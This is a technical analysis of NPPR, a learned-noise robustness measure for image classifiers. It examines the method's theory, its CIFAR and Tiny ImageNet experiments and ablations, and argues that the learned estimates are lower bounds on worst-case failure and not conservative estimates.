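A linear map and bicubic interpolation turn the short list $z$ into an image-sized array $v$. Bicubic interpolation is a standard way to enlarge pictures, in which each new value is a weighted sum of 16 neighbouring values in the smaller picture. The perturbation of colour value $i$ is then

$$\varepsilon_i=\gamma\tanh(v_i).$$

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no colour value can change by more than the radius $\gamma$. The radius is used only in this step, so an assessor can train the generator at one radius and test it at another by changing only $\gamma$.

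The interpolation excludes many perturbations because it produces smooth patterns, while some of the most harmful perturbations may change sharply from one pixel to the next. Even with a trained linear map, 128 numbers can reach only a thin surface within the 3,072-dimensional perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues also tried a generator that works directly on the pixels. It often found more harmful noise, but they left it out of the main experiments because training took a lot of computation and was very unstable.

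### Training on a margin, testing on failures

A failure count has no useful gradient, since a small change in the perturbation usually leaves the label unchanged. The program therefore minimises a smooth loss that depends on the margin $g$,

$$\ell(g)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,g+\kappa}\big),\qquad \kappa=1.$$

This function, called softplus, is close to zero for very negative margins and close to $g+\kappa$ for large positive ones. Minimizing it lowers the margin, and the constant $\kappa$ keeps the generator's gradient from becoming small as soon as the classifier begins to fail.

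The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and keep those that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Compute the mixture for each image, draw 32 blended perturbations, enlarge them and fit them into the budget.
3. Add them to the images, average the loss and adjust $\phi$ to reduce it. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for 50 passes through the training images.
4. Fix $\phi$ and keep the test images that the classifier labels correctly.
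5. Draw $M$ perturbations for each test image from the actual mixture, without blending, and report the share that leave the label correct.

Training is the slowest part. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass takes about 69 seconds on a single graphics card, so all 50 passes take just under an hour.

The distribution with the lowest loss does not always have the highest failure rate. Suppose one distribution always gives a margin of 0.5, so the classifier never fails and the loss is 1.70. Under another, the margin is −1 half the time and 5 the other half, so the classifier fails on 50% of perturbations, but the average loss is 3.35. Minimising the loss would therefore select the harmless distribution. Step 5 counts failures directly, so the reported score is still correct for the distribution the program found, but a more harmful one may exist.

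Separate test images also make the score less pessimistic, because the heads will probably predict harmful noise less well for images they were not trained on. To assess a single image, a program could train the heads on that image and count failures on fresh draws of noise. The evidence would be just as valid, because a harmful distribution is admissible however the program found it.

### Four ways for noise to depend on the image

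Wang and colleagues consider four settings, which differ in what the generator can use when it chooses a distribution.

| Setting | What the generator can vary | Example or use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing: one mixture for all images | Electronic noise, temperature drift |
| Label-dependent | Mixture weights, by correct label | Noise that differs between classes |
| Input-dependent | The whole mixture, by image features | Stronger noise in dark areas, blur that grows with speed |
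| Joint | Weights by label, means and covariances by image features | Noise related to both |

Allowing dependence can only lower the true infimum:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_\omega\big(1-p_x(\omega)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\inf_\omega\,\mathbb E_x\big[1-p_x(\omega)\big].$$

Here $p_x(\omega)$ is the failure probability for image $x$. Noise can do more harm when it is allowed to depend on the image, as in the example of fog and blur.

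The mixtures are also nested. A label-dependent generator becomes independent if its weights are the same for every label, and a joint generator becomes label-dependent if its means and covariances do not depend on the image. So with equally flexible heads and a perfect search, the joint setting would never give a higher score than the label-dependent one. If the joint score is higher on the same images by more than sampling error, the search has missed a more harmful distribution.

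### Why more components should matter less than expected

Wang and colleagues expect more components to give a more conservative estimate, because they enlarge the family of distributions. But a mixture can never do more harm than its worst component alone, as with the listed types of perturbation. If that component can be arbitrarily narrow, the generator can centre it on one failing perturbation and push the failure probability towards 1.

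In three of the settings, one component is therefore enough in principle. Extra components can help only by making the search easier, for instance by trying several regions of the budget at once. In the label-dependent setting, however, all labels share the same components and differ only in the weights, so with ten labels, up to ten components can be useful, one for each label.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that the components can represent familiar conditions such as fog, motion blur or low light. But the training loss rewards any pattern that lowers the margin, whether or not a camera could produce it, so an engineer would have to compare the learned patterns with real recordings before giving them such names.

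### What the theorems guarantee

Three results connect the program to the definition, and none of them bounds the distance between the reported score and the true infimum.

The blending in Gumbel-Softmax changes the training objective. Wang and colleagues bound the change by

$$(K-1)\,\Lambda\,\gamma\,e^{-C/\tau},$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how fast the loss can vary with the perturbation and $C$ is a positive constant. They assume that one component is uniquely dominant. The error does shrink as the temperature falls, but the exponential rate looks too optimistic. In some draws, the two highest values of $\ln\pi_k+G_k$ are almost equal, and the blend is then far from a clean choice even at a low temperature. For two components with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the losing component receives an average share of about 2.9% at $\tau=0.1$. With the constant from the proof, the exponential factor would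 be only 0.02%. The average share in fact falls roughly in proportion to $\tau$. This affects only training, because the final count uses draws from the actual mixture.

The next result concerns the search itself. Let $J$ be the average loss on the training images at a fixed temperature, and let $J^*$ be its infimum. After $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\,\|\nabla J(\phi_t)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\,(J(\phi_0)-J^*)}{\eta T}+\beta\eta\sigma^2.$$

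$\beta$ limits how sharply the gradient can change, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient estimates. The first term vanishes as the number of steps grows, while the second remains but shrinks with a smaller step size or more draws per step. Gradient descent thus approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero.

A stationary point need not be the global minimum. The generator may settle in a region where the lowest margin is 0.5 and every small adjustment raises the loss. It then produces no failures, even if the classifier always fails in another part of the budget. The tanh function can also stall the search. At $v_i=3$ its slope is only about 1% of the slope at zero, so a generator that moves to one edge of the budget early in training gets almost no gradient to move it back.

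The theorem does not quite describe the program either. It assumes plain gradient descent on a smooth objective, but Wang and colleagues use Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, and change the temperature during training. The classifiers they test also contain ReLU units, which make the objective non-smooth.

In Appendix B, Wang and colleagues turn to the restriction to Gaussian mixtures. Let $\mathcal Q_K$ be the set of admissible mixtures with $K$ components and $R_K$ the lowest robustness that any of them can produce. Then

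$$0\;\le\;R_K-\mathrm{NPPR}\;\le\;\sup_{\omega\in\mathcal A}\;\inf_{\tilde\omega\in\mathcal Q_K}\mathrm{TV}(\omega,\tilde\omega).$$

The bound holds because the failure probabilities under two distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between them. If every admissible distribution were within 0.05 of some mixture, and the network failed 30% of the time under the most harmful mixture, the worst-case failure probability would lie between 0.30 and 0.35.

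However, if point masses are admissible, the right-hand side equals 1, because a Gaussian mixture with proper covariances gives zero probability to any single perturbation and so has total variation distance 1 from a point mass. The inequality then shows only that two probabilities differ by at most 1. Excluding point masses does not help, because a density made of thousands of narrow, separate spikes is almost as far from every mixture of 12 components. Appendix B also includes the up-sampling in its version of the ideal value, so the inequality does not account for harmful perturbations that the up-sampling cannot produce.

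### The direction of the error

Let $\hat\omega$ be the learned distribution for one image, $R(\hat\omega)=1-p(\hat\omega)$ the robustness under it, and $\hat R$ the share of correct labels in the final count. Take $R_K$ to be the lowest robustness that the generator could produce, including its up-sampling. The total error is

$$\hat R-\mathrm{NPPR}=\underbrace{[\hat R-R(\hat\omega)]}_{\text{counting error}}+\underbrace{[R(\hat\omega)-R_K]}_{\text{search error}\;\ge\,0}+\underbrace{[R_K-\mathrm{NPPR}]}_{\text{family error}\;\ge\,0}.$$

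The counting error can have either sign and shrinks with more draws. The other two errors can only make the classifier look more robust than it is in the worst case. Since the learned distribution is one member of the admissible set,

$$p(\hat\omega)\;\le\;\sup_{\omega\in\mathcal A}p(\omega).$$

The failure probability under the learned distribution is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability, but a conservative estimate has to be an upper bound.

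Suppose the classifier fails on 30 of 100 fresh draws for one image. With 95% confidence, its failure probability under the learned distribution is at least 0.22, so the worst-case failure probability is also at least 0.22. The corresponding upper limit of 0.38 applies only to the learned distribution, and other noise in the budget could cause failures more often.

The running example shows how much the two values can differ. Suppose the only possible perturbation is a change in brightness $t$, measured as a fraction of the largest change allowed, and the margin is $3-4t$. If $t$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the margin has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the failure probability is 0.00135. Now let a generator draw $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and the same standard deviation, and set $t=\tanh z$. The classifier fails when $t\ge0.75$, which requires $z\ge0.973$.

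| Mean $m$ when training stops | Failure probability under the learned distribution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 |

The worst-case failure probability is 1, because the classifier always fails at full brightness. Every entry in the table is a valid lower bound on this probability. A program that stops at $m=0.5$ gives a failure rate far below the worst case, although it looks cautious because it is about 20 times the rate under the Gaussian noise.

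In Appendix B, Wang and colleagues concede the family error but not the search error, describing the estimator as "in general less conservative than the fully unrestricted NPPR objective". Their conference slides state that NPPR gives the most conservative robustness estimate over all admissible distributions, which is true of the definition but not of the number that the program computes.

The theory also does not guarantee that the program's score will be lower than the robustness under ordinary noise. Appendix B derives this ordering for the best possible mixture, if the ordinary noise distribution is itself one of the mixtures. Noise that is independent in each of 3,072 colour values does not meet this condition, because the generator uses only 128 or 256 random numbers. In the experiments, the scores were lower than the robustness under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, but this is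 an empirical finding about particular classifiers.

A learned distribution can still refute claims. If a supplier claims that a classifier fails on at most 1% of perturbations under any noise distribution within the budget, a learned distribution with a failure rate of 22% disproves the claim. A rate of 0.5% would leave it undecided.

### Requiring the noise to be spread out

The definition gives the same answer as adversarial robustness because a distribution can concentrate on a few failing perturbations. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) had already trained a generator of harmful perturbations while also rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An assessor could similarly require distributions to have a minimum entropy.

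This is equivalent to choosing a reference distribution and a radius. The entropy of a distribution on the budget falls short of the maximum by exactly its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If the shortfall is at most $r$, the worst-case failure probability is the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\;\le\;r,$$

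where $p_0$ is the failure probability under uniform noise. With $p_0=0.00135$ and $r=0.1$, this gives a worst case of 0.041. At $r=6.6$, the worst case reaches 1.

A limit of 6.6 is very strict for images. Uniform noise over only half the permitted range in each of 3,072 colour values has an entropy shortfall of 2,129. An entropy limit loose enough to include such ordinary noise would also allow distributions under which the classifier always fails. The assessor would need to know more about the noise than how spread out it is to get a useful bound.

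### Related work later in 2026

Two later papers by members of the same group at the University of Warwick use specified noise. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, cite NPPR as background but test classifiers under a fixed list of corruptions. A ResNet-18 labelled 90.68% of clean pathology images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. If these two corruptions were mixed in unknown proportions that were the same for every image, the average failure rate would be at most about 60%, the rate for motion blur alone, apart from sampling error.

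Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which is an upper bound on failure and so has the direction that a conservative estimate needs. They express it through the divergence between the noise distribution and a second distribution concentrated on inputs with a high loss. Written out, it is Markov's inequality applied to the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. When the classifier fails, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. Hence

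$$p(\omega_0)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\omega_0}[\text{loss}]}{\ln 2}.$$

For example, if the average loss is 0.01, the failure probability is at most 0.0144. But this average is over a known distribution $\omega_0$, which is Gaussian in their training method, and the average loss could be much higher under a different distribution.

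## Whether the learned estimates are conservative

A learned distribution can fall far short of the worst case. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, learned noise causes far more failures than ordinary random noise, but their tables also include much more harmful noise within the same budget.

### Failure rates under learned noise

Wang and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, WideResNet50 and VGG16) on CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. The noise could change each colour value by at most 16/255. The generator had seven components and used the joint setting, where the noise may depend on both the image and its label.

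For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the published robustness score is 76.29% under learned noise and 95.28% under Gaussian noise. The table gives all twelve results as failure rates, in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Uniform | Gaussian | Learned | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 2.79 | 4.72 | 23.71 | 100.00 |
| | ResNet50 | 5.06 | 7.58 | 13.16 | 100.00 |
| | WideResNet50 | 3.75 | 5.80 | 18.68 | 99.99 |
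| | VGG16 | 6.64 | 10.92 | 25.47 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 8.52 | 13.49 | 41.35 | 99.98 |
| | ResNet50 | 13.22 | 19.27 | 41.07 | 99.99 |
| | WideResNet50 | 11.76 | 17.12 | 41.12 | 99.99 |
| | VGG16 | 16.52 | 24.14 | 47.87 | 100.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet18 | 4.83 | 7.74 | 46.80 | 100.00 |
| | ResNet50 | 4.81 | 7.91 | 35.54 | 100.00 |
| | WideResNet50 | 3.81 | 6.40 | 40.12 | 100.00 |
| | VGG16 | 4.30 | 6.93 | 40.99 | 100.00 |

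Learned noise causes between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many failures as Gaussian noise. It also changes some rankings. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 fails less often than ResNet50 under Gaussian noise but almost twice as often under learned noise.

Some of this increase may have little to do with training the generator. The up-sampling makes neighbouring pixels change together, whereas independent changes partly cancel out inside the network. Within the budget, the learned noise also makes larger changes on average than uniform noise does. Running the same test with an untrained generator would separate these effects from the benefit of training.

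Adversarial training lowers every failure rate. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the rates fall to 0.16% under uniform noise, 0.22% under Gaussian noise, 4.41% under learned noise and 48.47% against AutoAttack. The generator for this test used features from a standard network instead of the adversarially trained one, which may have made the learned noise less harmful.

Wang and colleagues argue that scores under fixed noise saturate near 100% after adversarial training and become uninformative, while NPPR remains sensitive. The scores look saturated partly because they report success rates instead of failure rates. Under uniform noise, adversarial training cuts the failure rate from 2.79% to 0.16%, a factor of 17, which would be useful information for an engineer who expects uniform noise.

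The scores also need careful reading because each is accuracy under noise divided by accuracy on clean images. Some exceed 100% because noise can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Dividing by clean accuracy also means that a network that is usually wrong can score well. The adversarially trained WideResNet50 on CIFAR-100 has the best NPPR in its group, 94.28%, but labels only 21.10% of clean images correctly. Multiplying the two gives an accuracy of about 20% under learned noise. The standard WideResNet50 has an NPPR of 58.88%, but its accuracy under learned noise is about 42%.

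### More harmful noise in the same budget

In the joint setting, the true NPPR cannot exceed the score against AutoAttack, because a point mass on each failing perturbation is allowed. The true NPPR is therefore 0.00% for the standard ResNet18, compared with a learned score of 76.29%, and at most 51.53% for the adversarially trained ResNet18, compared with a learned score of 95.59%. Excluding point masses would make no practical difference.

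AutoAttack chooses a different perturbation for each image, so it does not determine the value for noise that cannot depend on the image. The ablation study by Wang and colleagues provides a check for those settings. They varied what the noise could depend on, the number of components, and the method of enlarging the short list of random numbers to an image. The next table shows their scores for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with seven components. A lower score means more harmful noise.

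| The noise may depend on | Trained up-sampling | Fixed up-sampling | No up-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25 | 73.28 | 52.73 |
| The label | 64.88 | 72.05 | 36.92 |
| The image | 84.17 | 82.18 | 69.00 |
| Both | 76.27 | 73.68 | 51.76 |

If the search were perfect, letting the noise depend on more information could never raise the score. But the image-dependent generator scored 84.17%, compared with 73.25% for the independent one, and the joint generator scored 11 points higher than the label-dependent one. These gaps are too large to be sampling error, so training must have failed to find the most harmful noise these generators could produce.

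The third column shows an even larger loss. Without up-sampling, the label-dependent score falls from 64.88% to 36.92%. That is a failure rate of 63%, compared with 24% for the same network in the main table. This noise also stays within the budget, so it is as admissible as the noise behind the main results.

The image-dependent scores are probably high partly because the generators were tested on new images. In an earlier version of the paper, the joint generator without up-sampling left 72.09% of classifications correct on training images and 84.10% on test images. An independent generator avoids this problem because it does not have to adapt to new images.

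### Components, training time and features

Wang and colleagues claim that more components give a more conservative estimate, and cite the joint setting, where the score falls from 78.59% with three components to 76.27% with seven and 73.11% with twelve. In the full ablation, however, the score rises in nine of the 24 steps from three to seven or from seven to twelve components. Some of these rises are tiny, but in the label-dependent setting with fixed up-sampling, the score rises from 72.05% to 75.76%.

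An assessor can improve a learned mixture without more training. For independent noise, the worst component alone causes failures at least as often as the whole mixture. With three components and trained up-sampling, the largest weight was 54%, so training had not reduced the mixture to a single component. The assessor can test each component separately, select the one with the highest failure rate, and count its failures on fresh draws.

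Longer training also helps. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues recorded the robustness score as training continued.

| Passes through the data | One component | Three components |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 300 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Both columns are still falling at 500 passes, whereas the main experiments stopped at 50. These counts are not directly comparable, because a pass through a small subset takes fewer optimisation steps. One component after 300 passes has the same score and training loss as three components after 100, which fits the idea that extra components mainly speed up the search.

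The choice of features affects the score even more. The generator normally takes its features from the classifier under assessment, but Wang and colleagues also tried every other pairing on CIFAR-10. When they assessed ResNet50 with features from ResNet18, its score fell from 86.81% to 80.12%. All four classifiers scored between 86.0% and 86.8% with ResNet50 features and between 75.0% and 80.1% with ResNet18 features. Replacing the feature network can therefore change the score more than replacing the classifier, so a difference between two classifiers' scores may come from the generators. The slides nevertheless present these results as evidence that NPPR is robust to the choice of features.

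The scores rise with the budget, as expected. For the standard ResNet18, the learned failure rate rises from 3.3% at a radius of 4/255 to 9.0% at 8/255, 23.7% at 16/255 and 47.5% at 32/255. Wang and colleagues found the same steady increase for all twelve networks. This is a useful sanity check, but a poor search could also produce this increase, because any fixed pattern tends to do more harm when it is larger.

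### Intermediate measures and weak attacks

NPPR scores lie between average-case and worst-case robustness. *Robustness between the worst and average case* proposes another intermediate measure, a norm of the loss under a fixed distribution. Wang and colleagues compare the two measures to see whether the earlier one already gives the same information as NPPR. On CIFAR-10, the earlier measure rises from 0.18 to 0.91 as the order of the norm increases, while NPPR is 0.76. On Tiny ImageNet, it reaches 1.04, while NPPR is 0.53. Wang and colleagues conclude from these differences that NPPR is not just another intermediate score.

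The numbers do not support that conclusion, because a higher norm of the loss means more harm, while a higher NPPR means less. The norm can also exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

A fairer comparison uses failures for both. The norm of order $k$ of a plain failure, taken over images and uniform noise together, is $p_0^{1/k}$, where $p_0$ is the average failure rate under uniform noise. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this equals the learned failure rate of 23.71% at $k\approx2.5$. The matching order is about 1.5 for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and about 4 for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. No single order reproduces all the learned failure rates, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion is probably right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the order is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the trained classifier.

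Wang and colleagues also tried a weak attack using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a perturbation in the direction that most increases the loss. From a random start, one step made ResNet18 fail on 13% of CIFAR-10 images, and three steps made it fail on 97%. The learned noise made it fail on 24%, so by this measure it is stronger than one step but much weaker than three.

### Natural corruptions

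Wang and colleagues argue that NPPR reflects a network's weakness to natural corruptions more accurately than fixed noise does. They tested salt-and-pepper noise, motion blur, a brightness change and JPEG compression, all at the mildest level. The table gives the standard ResNet18's robustness scores as percentages.

| Dataset | Gaussian | Learned | Salt-and-pepper | Motion blur | Brightness | JPEG |
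|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.28 | 76.29 | 83.63 | 73.65 | 99.66 | 97.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.51 | 58.65 | 69.03 | 60.18 | 99.40 | 92.21 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.26 | 53.20 | 71.61 | 33.78 | 99.96 | 99.33 |

The motion blur results give the argument some support. Averaged over the four standard networks, the failure rate under Gaussian noise is about 7% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Under motion blur it is 24% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on Tiny ImageNet, and under learned noise it is 20% and 41%. Learned noise therefore reveals a weakness on Tiny ImageNet that Gaussian noise does not. The evidence is less clear within a dataset. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise ranks the four networks in the same order as motion blur, while learned noise does not.

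Even mild motion blur causes more failures than the learned noise for seven of the twelve standard networks and all nine adversarially trained ones. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 fails on 66% of blurred images, compared with 47% under learned noise.

Despite the blur results, the learned estimate could still be conservative within its own budget. A radius of 16/255 allows each colour value to change by about 6% of its range, and blur can change a value by much more at a sharp edge. Salt-and-pepper noise also exceeds the budget because it turns whole pixels black or white. But an engineer whose camera moves cannot treat NPPR at 16/255 as a conservative estimate of the network's failure rate, and needs either a larger budget or a separate test for blur.

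### Sampling error and a change between versions

The main results have standard deviations of about 0.04 percentage points over repeated runs. Redrawing the noise for the same generator and images would be expected to produce a spread that small. With 32 draws per image, as in the training settings, that spread would be at most 0.08 points for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

A claim about new images also has to allow for the choice of test images. ResNet18 labels 8,772 of the 10,000 clean images correctly. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

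$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 8772}}\approx 0.0145,$$

or about 1.5 points either way at 95% confidence. A normal approximation would reduce this to 0.9 points or less, still more than 20 times the reported standard deviation. For the adversarially trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which labels only about 2,130 images correctly, the Hoeffding margin is 2.9 points.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) warns that approximate probabilistic methods can miss critical failures and overestimate robustness, and proposes exact hypothesis tests instead. Exact tests would count failures under the learned distribution more accurately, but they cannot show that the generator has missed a worse distribution.

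The change between the two versions of the paper is far larger. Both report an independent generator with three components whose largest mixture weight is 54.43% and smallest is 20.94%, so it is probably the same fitted generator. Its score at 16/255 fell from 95.85% in the earlier version to 81.27% in the published one. The uniform-noise score for ResNet18 also fell, from 99.60% to 97.21%. Uniform noise needs no training, so the cause is more likely a change in how the program scales or evaluates the noise than a better search. Only the earlier scores follow the order that theory predicts for dependent noise. Anyone comparing NPPR scores should check that they come from the same version of the code.

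### Computing cost

Evaluating the trained generator for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 takes 3.96 seconds on a single graphics card, compared with 2.55 seconds for Gaussian noise and 30.20 seconds for AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues describe AutoAttack as 7 to 30 times slower than NPPR, but by their timings it is about 5 to 24 times slower.

This comparison leaves out training the generator, which takes just under an hour, roughly 115 times as long as AutoAttack. For VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, training takes almost 14 hours and AutoAttack takes less than four minutes. Across all twelve networks, NPPR takes between 34 and 254 times as long as AutoAttack when training is included.

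An assessor can do less training by reusing one generator at several radii, but the estimate is then less conservative. A generator trained at 4/255 gave ResNet18 a score of 79.63% at 16/255, about three points higher than one trained at 16/255.

### The case for the measure

Wang and colleagues present NPPR as a bridge between adversarial and probabilistic robustness. They argue that adversarial robustness is too pessimistic a measure for sensor noise, changes in lighting and transmission errors, because nobody designs these perturbations to fool the network, and that a score under a fixed distribution is too optimistic, because the assessor seldom knows the true distribution. They describe NPPR as a more practical and realistic assessment of a network's vulnerability.

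The paper is right that an assessor should test more than uniform and Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 withstands 97% of uniform perturbations but fails on almost a quarter of the learned ones, which are smooth patterns drawn from a random distribution. An engineer who saw only the uniform result would have no reason to expect this higher failure rate.

The weakness in their argument is that NPPR gives an intermediate score because the generator is limited. If the search were perfect and the noise could depend on the image, the score would equal the adversarial one. The published score is higher because of the up-sampling, the number of training passes and the choice of features, none of which describes the noise in a camera. A better optimiser would lower the score even if the assessor learned nothing new about the noise.

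One could instead define the admissible set as the noise that the generator can produce. This removes the error caused by restricting the family, but the ablation shows that the search also misses harmful noise within the family. The assessor would also have to argue that real perturbations vary smoothly across the image, which is plausible for some changes in lighting but not for electronic noise that is independent in each pixel.

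### Pairing a learned distribution with an upper bound

The ablation provides a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. Under the most harmful learned distribution, from the label-dependent generator without up-sampling, ResNet18 fails on 63.08% of perturbations. To correct for selecting the most harmful of the 36 generators tested at this radius, we can divide the permitted 5% error among all 36. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality then gives a lower confidence limit of 61%. No valid method can therefore certify an average failure rate below 61% for all label-dependent noise in the budget.

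An upper bound requires a different argument. When the budget is the only constraint on the perturbations, a verification program can provide one by proving that some images have no failing perturbation. If it proved this for 30% of the images that the adversarially trained ResNet18 labels correctly, the worst-case average failure rate would be at most 70%. AutoAttack gives a lower bound of 48.5%. The learned rate of 4.4% would not tighten either bound.

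Learned noise is more useful when the assessor has a reference distribution and the noise cannot depend on the image. Suppose that the true noise is within a total variation distance of 0.05 from uniform noise. For the standard ResNet18, the failure rate is then at most

$$2.79\% + 5\% = 7.79\%.$$

The assessor can check how close this is to the worst case by mixing uniform noise (95%) with the most harmful noise found so far (5%). The mixture is within the permitted distance, so its failure rate is a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. The next table gives the results in per cent, before any allowance for sampling error.

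| The noise may depend on | Failure rate of the most harmful known noise | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.95 | 5.05 | 7.79 |
| The label | 63.08 | 5.80 | 7.79 |
| The image and label | 100.00 | 7.65 | 7.79 |

For label-dependent noise, the best possible method could lower the upper bound by only about two points. If the noise may also depend on the image, it could lower the bound by 0.14 points. An assessor who needs a lower failure rate than these reductions allow has to find evidence for a smaller distance or use a more robust network.
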